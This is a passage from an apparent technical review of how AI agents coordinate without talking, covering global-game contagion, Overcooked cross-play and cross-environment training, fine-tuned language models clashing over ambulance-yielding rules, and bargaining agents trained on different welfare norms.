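If the partner currently invests above $k$, the agent will invest above $(k + 0.1)/1.2$. Starting from 1, the cutoff falls to 0.92, 0.85, 0.79, 0.74 and eventually to 0.5. Staying out likewise spreads upwards from 0 to 0.5. Steiner and Stewart call this contagion. A chain of small steps links games that no agent would regard as similar.

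When agents learn across many values of $\theta$, all pairs learn to stay out at 0.4 and to invest at 0.6, regardless of how they started. If they played only the game with $\theta = 0.4$, whichever action they first agreed on would persist, and separate pairs could end up with different conventions. Learning across many values therefore makes partners interchangeable, but at 0.4 it gives them all lower payoffs than if they both invested.

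Steiner and Stewart proved that, in the long run, such learners behave as if they mistook their own exact observation for a noisy one while believing that everybody else saw the truth. With two agents and a symmetric similarity function, the cutoff is the same as in the global game, but with more agents it can differ. Suppose investing earns each of three agents $\theta$ if all three invest and $\theta - 1$ otherwise. In the global game, an agent at the cutoff considers it equally likely that zero, one or two others will invest, so the cutoff is 2/3. The learners' cutoff is 1/2, because in almost all past rounds near it, either both other agents invested or neither did.

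The shape of the similarity function also matters. If an agent gives 70% of the weight to rounds with a higher $\theta$ than the current one, the cutoff drops from 0.5 to 0.3. Suppose one firm trains two agents with symmetric weights and another trains two with these more optimistic weights. Each pair coordinates well, but if the firms swap agents at $\theta = 0.4$, the optimistic agent invests alone and loses 0.6. Two networks that generalise differently from one task to the next could fail to coordinate in the same way, even if both trained on exactly the same tasks.

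Of all the results so far, this one seems the most likely to carry over to reinforcement learners. In one version of the model, the agents see only their own payoffs and need not even know that they have a partner. A neural network that takes $\theta$ as an input also learns by something like similarity, since an adjustment for one value usually changes its behaviour at nearby values. The step from Steiner and Stewart's averages to a trained network is still an inference, however, and it depends on several conditions:

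- Training has to include tasks in which each action is best whatever the partner does, or the contagion has nowhere to start.
- Agents must not treat two neighbouring groups of tasks as completely unrelated. If all of them draw the same sharp boundary, no action can spread across it.
- Agents have to learn about actions they do not take. Steiner and Stewart give them this information, while reinforcement learners have to explore. The coordination results hold without it if agents reliably take the best action in the extreme tasks.

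Real training also has a limited memory. In simulations that Steiner and Stewart report, Hans Carlsson gave similar learners a finite memory. The learners came close to the predicted outcome within hundreds of rounds, even when they all began with the same action. But near the cutoff, their behaviour kept switching. Two agents saved at different points in such training could therefore choose different actions in tasks close to the cutoff.

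### Neighbours on a line and on a grid

In a large team, a robot may depend only on the robots next to it, so the whole team rarely needs to act together. Rospuskova, Tamuz and Zhang (2026), in *Local Global Games and Network Common Learning*, study this case with infinitely many agents in a network. The state is high or low with equal probability, and each agent receives a signal that is right more than half the time. Each agent also learns the signals of everyone within $r$ steps, then chooses a safe or a risky action. The safe action has a payoff of 0. The risky action has a payoff of $\alpha$ if the state is high and all the agent's neighbours also choose the risky action, and $-\beta$ otherwise.

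As $r$ grows, every agent becomes almost certain of the state. Whether that is enough for agents to take the risk depends on the shape of the network. On a line, all agents play safe however large $r$ is, provided that taking the risk requires enough confidence in their neighbours. On a two-dimensional grid with a large $r$, there are equilibria in which agents take the risk with high probability when the state is high.

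The explanation is the number of signals that an agent sees and its neighbour does not. On a line, there is always one. On a grid with $r = 10$, there are 21, and the number grows with $r$. Many unseen signals average out, so an agent can predict their combined content, but it cannot predict a single unseen signal. On the line, an agent whose evidence is only just good enough therefore has to worry that this signal will lead its neighbour to choose the safe action. The neighbour has the same worry about the next agent, and so on down the line. Rospuskova and colleagues compare the position on the line to the number of messages in Rubinstein's game.

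They describe the necessary agreement with a version of common p-belief called network q-belief. An agent has network q-belief if it gives a probability of at least $q$ to the event that the state is high and all its neighbours have the same kind of belief about their own neighbours, and so on outwards. With $q = \beta/(\alpha + \beta)$, this is exactly the condition for an equilibrium with successful risk-taking. A gain of 1 and a loss of 2 again give $q = 2/3$.

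The network that helps agents agree on a fact can be the wrong one for agreeing on a convention. Rospuskova and colleagues contrast their result with another 2026 study, by Hutchcroft, Rospuskova and Tamuz, in which agents only have to choose the same arbitrary option as their neighbours, such as a side of the road. Agents on a line can coordinate in that setting, and more efficiently than agents on a grid.

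On both the line and the grid, each agent receives its own payoff. An agent that plays safe does not bear the loss it causes a neighbor, so the failure on the line need not carry over to teams with a shared reward.

### Robots that decide whether to join in

Engineers have used global games to let robots divide up tasks without negotiating. In *On the coordination efficiency of strategic multi-agent robotic teams* (Vasconcelos and Touri, 2023), a remote server broadcasts the difficulty $X$ of a task to all robots over separate noisy channels. A robot that joins receives a benefit that grows with the number of others that join, minus $X$, and a robot that stays out gets 0. If there are two robots and the benefit of having a partner is 1, this is the investment game again, with $\theta = 1 - X$.

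They measure coordination efficiency as the average probability that a robot takes the action that would be best for the group if everybody knew $X$. They derive an upper limit on this probability that depends only on the noise in the channels, so no policy, trained or designed, can exceed it.

They also compare equilibrium policies with a simpler rule, under which each robot treats its best estimate of the difficulty as exact. The equilibrium policies can give the robots a higher expected payoff but less efficient coordination, because a robot that allows for noise may stay out of a promising task to avoid tackling it alone. A team trained for reward may therefore look worse than one using the simpler rule if designers measure only how often the robots choose the right action.

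Letting the robots exchange their readings complicates the decision. Mahdavifar and colleagues study agents that receive noisy copies of one another's readings. They consider the natural rule in which each agent combines all its readings into one best estimate and acts if that estimate is on the right side of a threshold, and they prove that no set of such thresholds is an equilibrium.

Two robots can have the same estimate of the task's difficulty for different reasons. One may have read the task as hard and heard from its partner that it is easy, and the other the opposite. A partner relies most on its own reading, so the first robot has more reason to expect its partner to join and should be more willing to join too. Mahdavifar and colleagues show that a more complicated threshold, which treats a robot's own reading and the reports separately, does give an equilibrium if the noise is large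 enough. They suspect that at some lower noise levels no symmetric equilibrium of this type exists.

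## Training across many kitchens

Steiner and Stewart's learners became interchangeable because they learned from many similar games instead of one. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) took a comparable approach with neural networks, training each agent in millions of different kitchens, always with a copy of itself as the partner. These agents then did better with unfamiliar partners than agents that had practised in a single kitchen. But every agent's kitchens came from the same generator, so the experiment did not test what happens when two designers train their agents in different kinds of kitchen.

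### The cooking game

Overcooked, the simulated kitchen from several earlier experiments, is a simplified version of a video game. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) introduced it as a test in which coordination is hard but reinforcement learning works well. Two cooks share a small grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps, pour the soup into a dish and serve it. Each serving earns both cooks 20 points. At every step, a cook moves in one of four directions, stands still, or "interacts" with whatever it is facing, for example by putting an onion on a counter.

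Most studies use the same five kitchens. Cramped Room is a small room where the cooks mainly have to stay out of each other's way. In Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination, a counter divides the room in two, and in Forced Coordination neither cook can make soup alone. Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit each have a block of counter in the middle and a narrow path around it.

Two cooks on such a path never collide if they walk in the same direction, but they meet head-on if they walk in opposite directions. In Counter Circuit, Jha and colleagues found that the cooks from one training run circled clockwise, and the one at the top did more of the work. In another run, they circled anticlockwise, and the one at the bottom did more. Cooks from these two runs struggled to work together.

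### Clashes and unfamiliar situations

In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained ten self-play agents with different seeds in each kitchen and measured how well the agents worked together. They then repeated the experiment with extra starting situations.

| Kitchen | Self-play | Cross-play | Self-play, extra situations | Cross-play, extra situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
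| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

The extra situations test whether agents fail because their conventions clash or because a new partner leads them into positions they have never seen. Gessler and colleagues illustrate the second possibility with a variant of the cat-and-dog game. Alice sees the animal and presses one of several buttons, which lights a numbered bulb. An even number always means one animal and an odd number the other, so Bob can guess correctly without an agreed code. But Bobs trained by self-play failed with new Alices, because each had only seen the bulbs for the buttons its own partner usually pressed. A Bob that trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with every Alice.

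In Overcooked, the researchers collected situations from games between all pairs of the ten agents. Each agent then continued to train with itself, but started its episodes in those situations. This got it used to positions an unfamiliar partner might leave it in, although it never trained with one.

Gessler and colleagues conclude that most of the gap between self-play and cross-play comes from unfamiliar situations. This is convincing for Forced Coordination, where the gap shrank from 61 to 8 points. But it only shrank from 118 to 71 in Coordination Ring and from 104 to 44 in Counter Circuit, so clashes over direction may still account for a good part of the gap in those two. The method also needs games with the agent's test partners, which designers who don't know each other could not arrange.

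### A generator for kitchens

Varied kitchens might give agents similar experience without any games between future partners. Jha and colleagues' generator makes a kitchen as follows:

1. It picks the walls of one of the five standard kitchens and empties the room.
2. It puts an onion pile, a pile of plates, a pot and a serving counter on parts of the wall that a cook can reach.
3. It adds more of each on the remaining wall.
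4. It places the two cooks at random, in separate halves if a counter divides the room.
5. It turns half of the kitchens by 90 degrees and fills the space around them with wall, up to a size of 9 by 9.
6. It starts again if the pots, piles and serving counters are in the same places as in a kitchen reserved for testing.

This method can produce up to $1.16 \times 10^{17}$ kitchens, each with one of five floor plans. The researchers reserved the five standard kitchens for testing, so the agents had never trained in them, but they had trained in rooms of the same shape.

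Training looks for the policy with the highest average score over all kitchens when both cooks use it:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{m \sim \mathcal{M}}\big[S(\pi, \pi, m)\big]$$

Here $m$ is a kitchen from the generator $\mathcal{M}$, and $S$ is the score. Training with a pool of partners instead keeps $m$ fixed and varies one of the two policies. Jha and colleagues' method, cross-environment cooperation (CEC), uses IPPO and a network with memory.

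For comparison, they trained agents in each standard kitchen with plain IPPO, Fictitious Co-Play (FCP) and E3T. E3T is a form of self-play in which the partner acts partly at random and an extra network learns to predict other agents' actions. Every method used 3 billion training steps and six seeds.

### Scores with partners from other runs

In the five standard kitchens, CEC agents from different runs averaged about 131 points when playing together. Agents trained with the other three methods scored lower, even though they had trained in the kitchens used for the test. CEC agents scored higher still after another 100 million steps of training in the test kitchen.

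Jha and colleagues also tested all the agents in 100 new kitchens from the generator, where FCP and E3T agents earned no reward. The researchers suspect that these agents had learned sequences such as "move to the third cell from the left and interact" instead of how to make soup. CEC agents with extra training in one kitchen did worse in the new kitchens than ordinary CEC agents.

The results from the 100 kitchens therefore mainly measure skill. The standard kitchens test coordination more fairly, but even there a higher cross-play score can come from better cooking as well as fewer clashes.

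In a simpler game, two agents start on opposite sides of an open grid and earn points while they stand on two different goal squares. In the test, both goals are equally far from both agents, so which agent takes which goal is a matter of convention. Self-play agents from different runs coordinated poorly. Cross-environment cooperation (CEC) agents, trained with random positions, reached a normalised score of 0.931, while an agent that always responded perfectly would reach 0.955.

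Varied training helped much less when there were more workable conventions. Adding a second pair of goals raised the number of conventions from two to four, and the CEC agents' score fell to 0.404. They still did better than agents trained with a pool of partners, which scored 0.251, and self-play agents, which scored 0.083.

### Eighty people in two kitchens

Jha and colleagues also recruited 80 people online, 40 for Coordination Ring and 40 for Counter Circuit. Each person played 200-step rounds with agents trained with the different methods, in random order, and answered seven questions after every round.

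When paired with people, CEC agents scored significantly higher than FCP agents but lower than E3T agents, which had trained in the test kitchen. People nevertheless rated the CEC agents as the most adaptive, most consistent and least frustrating, and collided with them least often. The researchers suggest that CEC agents give way to people and go along with their plans, which lowers the score if the plan is poor.

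These ratings matter because an agent can score well by ignoring its partner and doing everything itself. But they do not show that the agent recognised what a person was trying to do, since an agent that always steps aside would also seem considerate.

### Habits that work in every kitchen

The proposed explanation for CEC's success is that training stops reinforcing habits tied to one layout. If the pot moves in every episode, going to the third cell from the left no longer reliably earns reward. What remains should be behaviour that works in most kitchens, such as going to wherever the pot is and avoiding collisions. Other-Play does something similar, but it shuffles labels rather than kitchen layouts.

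As with Other-Play, a habit can survive the shuffling if it works in every layout. Suppose two agents have to meet at one of two goals whose positions change every time. They will always meet if both follow the rule "go to the goal farther left", or if both follow "go to the higher goal". But if each follows a different rule, they will choose the same goal only about half the time, however many layouts they have seen. In kitchens, "always walk clockwise" is a rule of this kind.

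Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, tested CEC in a game with two such goals. The agents coped well with new goal positions with a familiar partner, but their scores dropped with a new partner. The researchers also studied eight agents trained across many kitchens as they played Coordination Ring. When holding an onion in the bottom left corner, some agents preferred to set off clockwise and others anticlockwise.

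Zhang and colleagues also measured how much agents in a pool differ from each other:

$$D = H(\bar{\pi}) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H(\pi^{(i)})$$

$H$ is the entropy of the action probabilities in a given situation, $\bar{\pi}$ is the average of the $n$ policies, and the researchers average $D$ over many situations. $D$ is 0 for two cooks who each choose a pot by tossing a coin, and 0.69 for two who always use different pots. MEP's measure of variety does not distinguish these two cases.

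Over the five standard kitchens, $D$ averaged 0.299 for CEC agents, trained in many kitchens, and 0.309 for FCP's pool of agents, trained in one. The varied training therefore hardly made agents more alike on average, although it had a larger effect in Coordination Ring, where $D$ was 0.245 for CEC and 0.384 for FCP. The comparison is rough because the researchers measured each pool in situations from its own games. Still, it suggests that CEC agents do better with new partners mainly because they can cope with different habits, and less because they lack habits of their own.

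### Many kitchens and many partners

If agents trained across kitchens still have habits, a designer could also train them with varied partners. Jha and colleagues tried this by combining CEC with E3T's partly random partner, but the combination scored 28 points in the standard kitchens instead of 131. They attribute the low score to the added noise and expect the combination to need larger networks and longer training.

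Zhang and colleagues had more success when they trained a new agent in varied kitchens with partners from a pool of CEC agents. As in FCP, the pool included copies from earlier in training. The new agent also had to predict the kitchen's next state, which requires anticipating its partner's move. Cross-play scores were clearly lower without this extra task.

In the game with two goals, their agents scored about twice as much as CEC agents when both the partner and the positions were new. Their agents also came first in a study with 73 people in two kitchens, Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, even though they had not trained in either kitchen and four of the five competing methods had.

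A test can show whether an agent adapts to its partner only if the best action depends on the partner. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) treats this condition as critical. Zhang and colleagues found a good example, in which an agent holds an onion next to a pot that contains one onion, while another pot farther up contains two. With a well-trained partner, the agent tends to use the nearer pot, presumably because it expects the partner to add the last onion. With a poorly trained partner, it tends to go to the other pot and complete a soup itself.

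This is better evidence of adaptation than a high score. But the researchers concede that the agent's memory mostly reflects a partner's general skill rather than what the partner intends to do next. An agent could adjust well to beginners and still misjudge which way an expert will walk around the counter.

### Choosing the hard cases

Many random kitchens are too easy to teach an agent much. You, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, therefore choose kitchens and partners together. They generated 6,000 solvable kitchens and trained the agent in this way:

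1. The partners are frozen copies of the agent from earlier in training. Each has a list of the 1,000 kitchens where the agent has scored lowest with it.
2. The program picks the partner whose list contains the lowest score.
3. It then picks either a kitchen from that list, with a preference for low scores, or a new one at random.
4. After the game, it updates the list. From time to time, it adds a copy of the current agent to the partners.

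Similar methods for competitive games choose training environments by regret, the difference between the best possible score and the agent's actual score. You et al. use the score itself, which worked better than regret when the agent played with a program that imitates human players. In a study with 20 people, their agent scored highest in four of five new kitchens, but not in the hardest one.

However, a low score is an imperfect guide to where the agent should train next. Suppose the best possible score is 40 in one kitchen and 200 in another, and the agent scores 40 and 100. Its score is lower in the first kitchen, but it has nothing left to learn there. Regret, the gap between the best possible score and the agent's score, is 0 in the first kitchen and 100 in the second, so choosing by regret would correctly select the second. Nobody knows the best possible score, though, so these methods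 have to estimate it. You et al. acknowledge that their method can choose cases that are too hard to learn from, and that earlier copies of one agent do not make a very diverse pool of partners.

### What variety costs

Jha and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which training on varied levels helped agents cooperate on new ones. The agents trained on between 1 and 10,000 levels in four games: harvesting apples, navigating traffic, Overcooked and capture the flag. In all four, training on more levels led to better results on new levels, and the gap between results on familiar and new levels nearly disappeared at around 1,000 training levels.

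Training on more levels sometimes made teams worse on familiar ones. In Overcooked, teams did best on a familiar level after training on 100 or 1,000 levels, and worse after 10,000. Training with a larger pool of partners helped in Overcooked and capture the flag but made no significant difference in the other two games.

A thousand levels may thus be enough for an agent to learn the task, but a designer cannot infer from this how many it needs to cope with new partners. The kind of kitchen may matter as much as the number. According to Jha and colleagues, agents trained in varied kitchens in Ruhdorfer and colleagues' Overcooked Generalisation Challenge still did poorly with new partners in new kitchens. Jha and colleagues also point out that the challenge's generator could produce kitchens in which the task was impossible.

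CEC needs only modest computing power. At the reported speed of 10 million steps a minute, 3 billion steps take five hours on one graphics processor. The resulting agent can work in any kitchen of this kind, whereas a pool-based agent must be retrained for each one. CEC agents were still improving when training ended, so reaching their best result would take longer than five hours. Zhang and colleagues' method needs much more computation because it trains six partners and the final agent for 3 billion steps each, or 21 billion in total.

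### Who trained in which kitchens

Each CEC agent trained in about 12 million kitchens, at roughly 256 steps per kitchen. Two runs would rarely produce the same kitchen, at least on the larger floor plans, but both used the same five floor plans equally often and placed the furniture by the same rules. Their agents therefore trained on different samples from the same distribution of kitchens, whereas agents from two firms with their own simulators would train on different distributions.

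Jha and colleagues paired CEC agents with agents that had trained only in the test kitchen. The CEC agents did about as well as pool-based agents, and one could work with both the clockwise and the anticlockwise cooks in Counter Circuit. Since all three had trained by IPPO, this is good evidence that an agent with varied training can cope with a partner that knows only one kitchen. However, the partner was tested in the kitchen it had trained in, where it knew how to cook.

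You et al. paired agents trained with different curricula. All the curricula used the same 6,000 kitchens, but You et al.'s favoured hard ones and a competing method's increasingly favoured easy ones. You et al.'s agents did better than the other agents when paired with partners trained by a different method. The methods also differed in how they chose partners, so the result does not isolate the effect of kitchen choice.

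The experiments with four games varied the training levels most directly, by pairing agents that had trained on different numbers of levels. In Overcooked, on a level that both agents knew, teams generally did worse if one agent had trained only on that level and the other had trained on more. Two agents that both knew only that level worked together fairly well, but they probably came from the same training run. The mixed teams may therefore have done worse because their agents came from different runs, not because they had trained on different levels. On new levels, agents benefited from both their own varied training and their partner's.

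None of these experiments compares pairs of agents trained on the same kitchen generator with pairs trained on different ones, such as one that makes narrow galleys and one that makes open kitchens. The additional harm from training on different layouts is therefore unknown.

### When only one cook knows the recipe

In the standard game, both cooks see the whole kitchen, so neither has to tell the other anything. Gessler and colleagues argue that this makes it a poor test of coordination. Their new version, OvercookedV2, has several recipes, and the cooks see only what is near them. In some kitchens, only one cook can see which recipe to make.

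| Kitchen and training | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Demo Cook Simple, ordinary self-play | 172 | 36 |
| Demo Cook Simple, extra situations | 170 | 112 |
| Test-Time Simple, ordinary self-play | 145 | −81 |
| Test-Time Simple, extra situations | 161 | −55 |
| Test-Time Simple, Other-Play | 121 | −3 |

In Demo Cook, the informed cook can reveal the recipe by putting the right ingredient in the pot. Practice in extra situations helped a lot because the meaning of this action is obvious. In the Test-Time kitchen, the cooks have to work out a code during play, and their only feedback is confirmation of a correct delivery. More varied situations helped little there, since a cook that has seen every position still does not know what its partner's signal means.

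Gessler and colleagues trained their agents separately in each kitchen, and Zhang and colleagues left tests in OvercookedV2 to future work. Training across kitchens would probably stop agents from using an ingredient on the middle counter as a signal, because the counter's position would change from kitchen to kitchen. But it would not stop them from agreeing that two steps to the left mean one recipe and two steps to the right another, since that code works in any kitchen with enough room to move.

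## Agents taught different rules by their designers

In most of the experiments so far, agents developed clashing conventions by accident during training. A designer can also teach an agent a convention directly. Two such agents clash whenever their designers chose different rules, and more training only makes each agent follow its own rule more reliably.

### Making way for an ambulance

Hammond and colleagues tested this with two copies of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model. They fine-tuned the copies, meaning they trained them further on extra examples.

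1. GPT-4 wrote questions and answers about driving rules, which the researchers reviewed by hand.
2. One copy learned the American rule of moving right for an emergency vehicle. The other learned the Indian rule of moving left.
3. In each simulation, an ambulance approached from behind on a two-lane road. Another model, GPT-4 Vision, described the scene in words to both copies.
4. Each copy chose an action, such as "move to right lane" or "maintain speed".

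A simulation counted as a failure if conflicting moves blocked the ambulance. The fine-tuned pair failed in 31 of 40 simulations (77.5%), and two copies without fine-tuning failed in 2 of 40 (5%). The 95% Wilson confidence intervals are about 62% to 88% and 1% to 17%, so chance does not explain the difference.

The result is unsurprising, since one model had learned to go right and the other to go left. In the nine unexpected successes, either a model did not follow its rule or the scene left room for the ambulance anyway.

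The researchers also do not report a control that paired two models that had learned the same rule, so the failures might have occurred because fine-tuning made both models worse drivers in general. A clash of rules is a much more likely cause, but two "American" models failing in about 5% of simulations would have confirmed it.

The experiment used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, without reward or trial and error. It therefore shows what happens once agents have clashing rules, but it doesn't show how reinforcement learners acquire such rules. The models are also several generations old, and Hammond and colleagues warn that their simple set-up may not reflect real driving, which involves complex sensors and continuous control.

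This clash is easy to fix by having every car follow the law of the country it is driving in. Rules that are not set by law are harder to deal with.

### Current models that cannot talk

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* tested newer language models in nine small games, including the cat-and-dog game. In this version, Alice shows Bob the animal by removing a wall, which carries a 5-point penalty. Signalling with the light still has no penalty. A correct guess still earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10, but Bob can also quit for a small reward instead of guessing.

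If Bob reads the light as Alice intended with probability $q$, and always guesses, signalling earns

$$10q - 10(1-q) = 20q - 10$$

on average. This beats the 5 points for removing the wall only if $q$ is above 0.75. With two equally natural codes, $q$ is 0.5 and signalling earns nothing.

The prompt told the models that they would be tested with unfamiliar partners, but many pairs of different models still scored well below 5. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, noted that there was no inherent reason to prefer either code and chose "on" for the cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, described "on" for the dog as the natural convention.

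Nobody had taught either model what a light means. Each apparently treated its own first idea as the obvious one, but that idea could change with the prompt. GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 75% of trials, but in only about 5% when the prompt said that its partner was an identical copy. In the rest of those trials, it turned the light on whichever animal it saw.

More capable models did not reliably do better. Two small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, nearly always removed the wall. Among newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed it more often when they reasoned longer, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2.

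Another game offered two sensible ways to choose a lever. One lever paid slightly more, 1.01, and another had a big red arrow on it. When the researchers had models write programs to play this game, Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six of its programs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payoff. Programs that follow these different rules fail to coordinate when paired.

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) compared more than 20 models with people in games without communication and found that the models often coordinated as well as people or better. They relied on focal points, which are options that stand out to everyone, but they consistently failed when the focal point depended on numerical common sense or on culture.

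The two studies are compatible. Models from different companies were trained on much of the same text, so they can choose the same option when one clearly stands out. This shared training doesn't help when no option stands out, as with the light, or when two do, as with the levers. Which side to take for an ambulance depends on the country, so that case seems closer to the cultural ones.

### A shared page of advice

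*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* also tested a remedy that requires very little from the designers. They agree on a short text, called a coordination-friendly definition, and each adds it to their own model's instructions. The handwritten version, which is roughly Other-Play's principle in plain English, instructs the model to avoid any signalling code that it could swap for an equivalent one and any division of roles that it could just as well reverse.

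With this text, models that chose their moves directly consistently removed the wall and earned 5 points. Across the nine games, Grok 4.1 Fast failed less often in six and GPT-5.2 in five. Models that wrote a whole program in advance improved in only two games.

The advice can also make models too cautious. In games with enough rounds to build a convention, they kept taking the safe option instead.

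The researchers then had GPT-5.4 search for a better text, using scores from two of the games. The text it found is about a third as long as the handwritten one and worked better for Grok 4.1 Fast. It tells the model to prefer actions that would still be reasonable under several plausible interpretations by the partner.

### Letting the models talk

Two cars could avoid blocking the ambulance with a single message, "moving right". Hammond and colleagues point out that agents must first notice that they need to coordinate, which may not be obvious in an unfamiliar situation. They must also connect words to actions in the same way, so that "right" means the same lane to both cars.

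*CooperBench* (2026) studied language-model coding agents that work together and found that communication alone did not improve their coordination. The agents failed to pass on key information, did not do what they had promised, and misjudged what their partners were doing. Unreliable messages may be worse than none, for example when a car announces "moving right" and then stays where it is.

*Sanzaru* (2026) divided information, communication and the power to act among the members of a team, in seven families of puzzles. Some teams invented surprisingly expressive codes. Others never established a shared code, or their members came to use it differently. Agents even tried to send messages that the recipient could not receive, although their instructions described their teammates' limitations. (The e-mail game has a different problem, because there the agents reason perfectly and the channel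 loses messages.)

Communication can matter more when agents' goals conflict. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) compared negotiations with and without messages and found that communication was necessary. When competition was strong, pairs of different models did better than pairs of the same model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini reached a joint efficiency of 79.8%, higher than the stronger of the two reached with a copy of itself. This advantage shrank as the agents' goals became more compatible, and the weaker model began to hold back the stronger one.

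A difference in training is not always a handicap. Two copies of one model may make the same choice at the same time, which is useful when they must meet but harmful when they must divide something up.

### Two fair ways to choose a concert

Real designers often care about the outcome, unlike those in the driving test, who didn't care which side both cars took. Thomas Schelling described a buyer's agent who has authority to pay at most $16,000 for a house. If the seller knows this and has made no commitment of his own, the buyer gets that price. If the seller has already committed himself to $19,000, there is no sale.

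Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues compare trained agents to such bargainers in *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, a working draft from March 2021. A trained policy commits its owner to some division of the benefits, even if the owner never considered how to divide them.

The published version, in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov et al., 2021), uses a game called Bach or Stravinsky. Two players each choose a concert, and both earn nothing if they choose different ones. Player 1's payoff is listed first.

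| | Player 2: Bach | Player 2: Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1: Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both concerts are equilibria, and both are Pareto-optimal, which means no other outcome makes one player better off without making the other worse off. Player 1 prefers Bach and player 2 prefers Stravinsky. Stastny and colleagues call a game a bargaining problem if it has several Pareto-optimal equilibria and the players disagree about which is best.

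A welfare function combines all players' payoffs into one number that measures how good an outcome is for the group. It should be impartial, so that swapping the players doesn't change the number. Three common ones are the sum of the payoffs (utilitarian), the smallest payoff (egalitarian) and the product of the players' gains over what they get without an agreement (Nash). Here the players get 0 without an agreement.

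| Outcome | Player 1 | Player 2 | Sum | Smaller payoff | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both Bach | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Both Stravinsky | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Toss a coin both can see | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

Each welfare function picks a different row, so two designers who both want to be fair could choose different functions and build agents that never meet at a concert. Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement.

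It cannot occur in some games. If the payoffs were 3, 2 for Bach and 2, 3 for Stravinsky, the coin toss would be acceptable under every impartial welfare function. An impartial standard can also rule out some demands. If one equilibrium pays 15, 10 and another pays 1, 11, no impartial welfare function ranks the second higher, although player 2 prefers it.

### Training for different norms

Stastny and colleagues had agents play the concert game repeatedly. They used two learning methods that are good at producing cooperation in games such as the prisoner's dilemma, where there is only one obvious way to cooperate.

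The first, approximate Markov tit-for-tat, takes a welfare function as an input. It trains one policy that maximises this function and another that punishes the partner, and it switches to punishment when the partner seems to be cheating. The researchers used the utilitarian function and an inequity-averse one:

$$w^{IA} = V_1 + V_2 - \beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,|e_1 - e_2|\,\big]$$

$V_1$ and $V_2$ are the players' returns, $e_1$ and $e_2$ are running totals of their recent rewards, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for inequality. If $e_1$ and $e_2$ were the payoffs of one round, Bach would score $5 - 3\beta$ and Stravinsky 4, so Stravinsky would score higher once $\beta$ exceeded 1/3.

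The draft gives average payoffs per round over 40 training runs:

| Norms of the two agents | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both utilitarian, same run | 3.97 | 1.01 |
| Both utilitarian, different runs | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| Both inequity-averse, same run | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Both inequity-averse, different runs | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| One of each | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Agents from different runs lose almost none of their payoff if they share a norm, but all of it if their norms differ, whichever player has which norm. The total loss follows from the payoff table, as in the driving test, because one agent always goes to Bach and the other always to Stravinsky. The researchers discarded some runs in which agents trained on the utilitarian function had settled on Stravinsky, so the norms were more distinct than ordinary training would have made them.

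The second method is more informative because nobody gave it a norm. Learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA) takes into account that the partner is learning too. If $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the parameters of the two policies, player 1 changes its own by

$$\delta\,\nabla_{\theta_1}V_1 + \delta\eta\,\big[\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1\big]^{T}\,\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2$$

where $\delta$ and $\eta$ set the size of the steps. The first term is ordinary learning. The second changes player 1's behaviour so that player 2's next update will benefit player 1.

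In the concert game, nearly all LOLA runs ended close to one of the three results in the welfare table: always Bach, always Stravinsky, or alternating between them. Partners from the same run averaged payoffs of 2.69 and 1.34, while partners from different runs averaged about half as much, 1.30 and 0.70. Agents can therefore learn conflicting norms that their designers didn't choose, because the norm each agent learns can depend on the random seed. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, LOLA agents from different runs all cooperated.

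### A coin that one player may take

The researchers also built a gridworld with two kinds of coin. Both players have to step on a cooperation coin at the same moment to collect it. Only the player of the matching colour can collect a disagreement coin. Their combined reward is highest if they always take cooperation coins, but one player then gains more than the other. An inequity-averse norm lets the disadvantaged player sometimes take a disagreement coin.

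The scores below are for agents trained by the tit-for-tat method. A score of 1 means the pair did as well as possible by at least one of the two norms, and 0 means cooperation failed. The rows show one player's norm and the columns the other's. An agent marked "either" can switch between the two norms.

| | Utilitarian | Inequity-averse | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
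| Inequity-averse | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Different norms are disastrous in one arrangement (0.12) and almost harmless in the other (0.92), probably depending on whether each agent's norm favours that agent. If the advantaged player is utilitarian and the other is inequity-averse, the inequity-averse player takes an extra coin that it considers fair, and the utilitarian player sees this as cheating and punishes it. Stastny and colleagues did observe agents punishing such moves. If the norms are swapped, the advantaged player would tolerate its partner taking an extra coin, but the partner never takes one.

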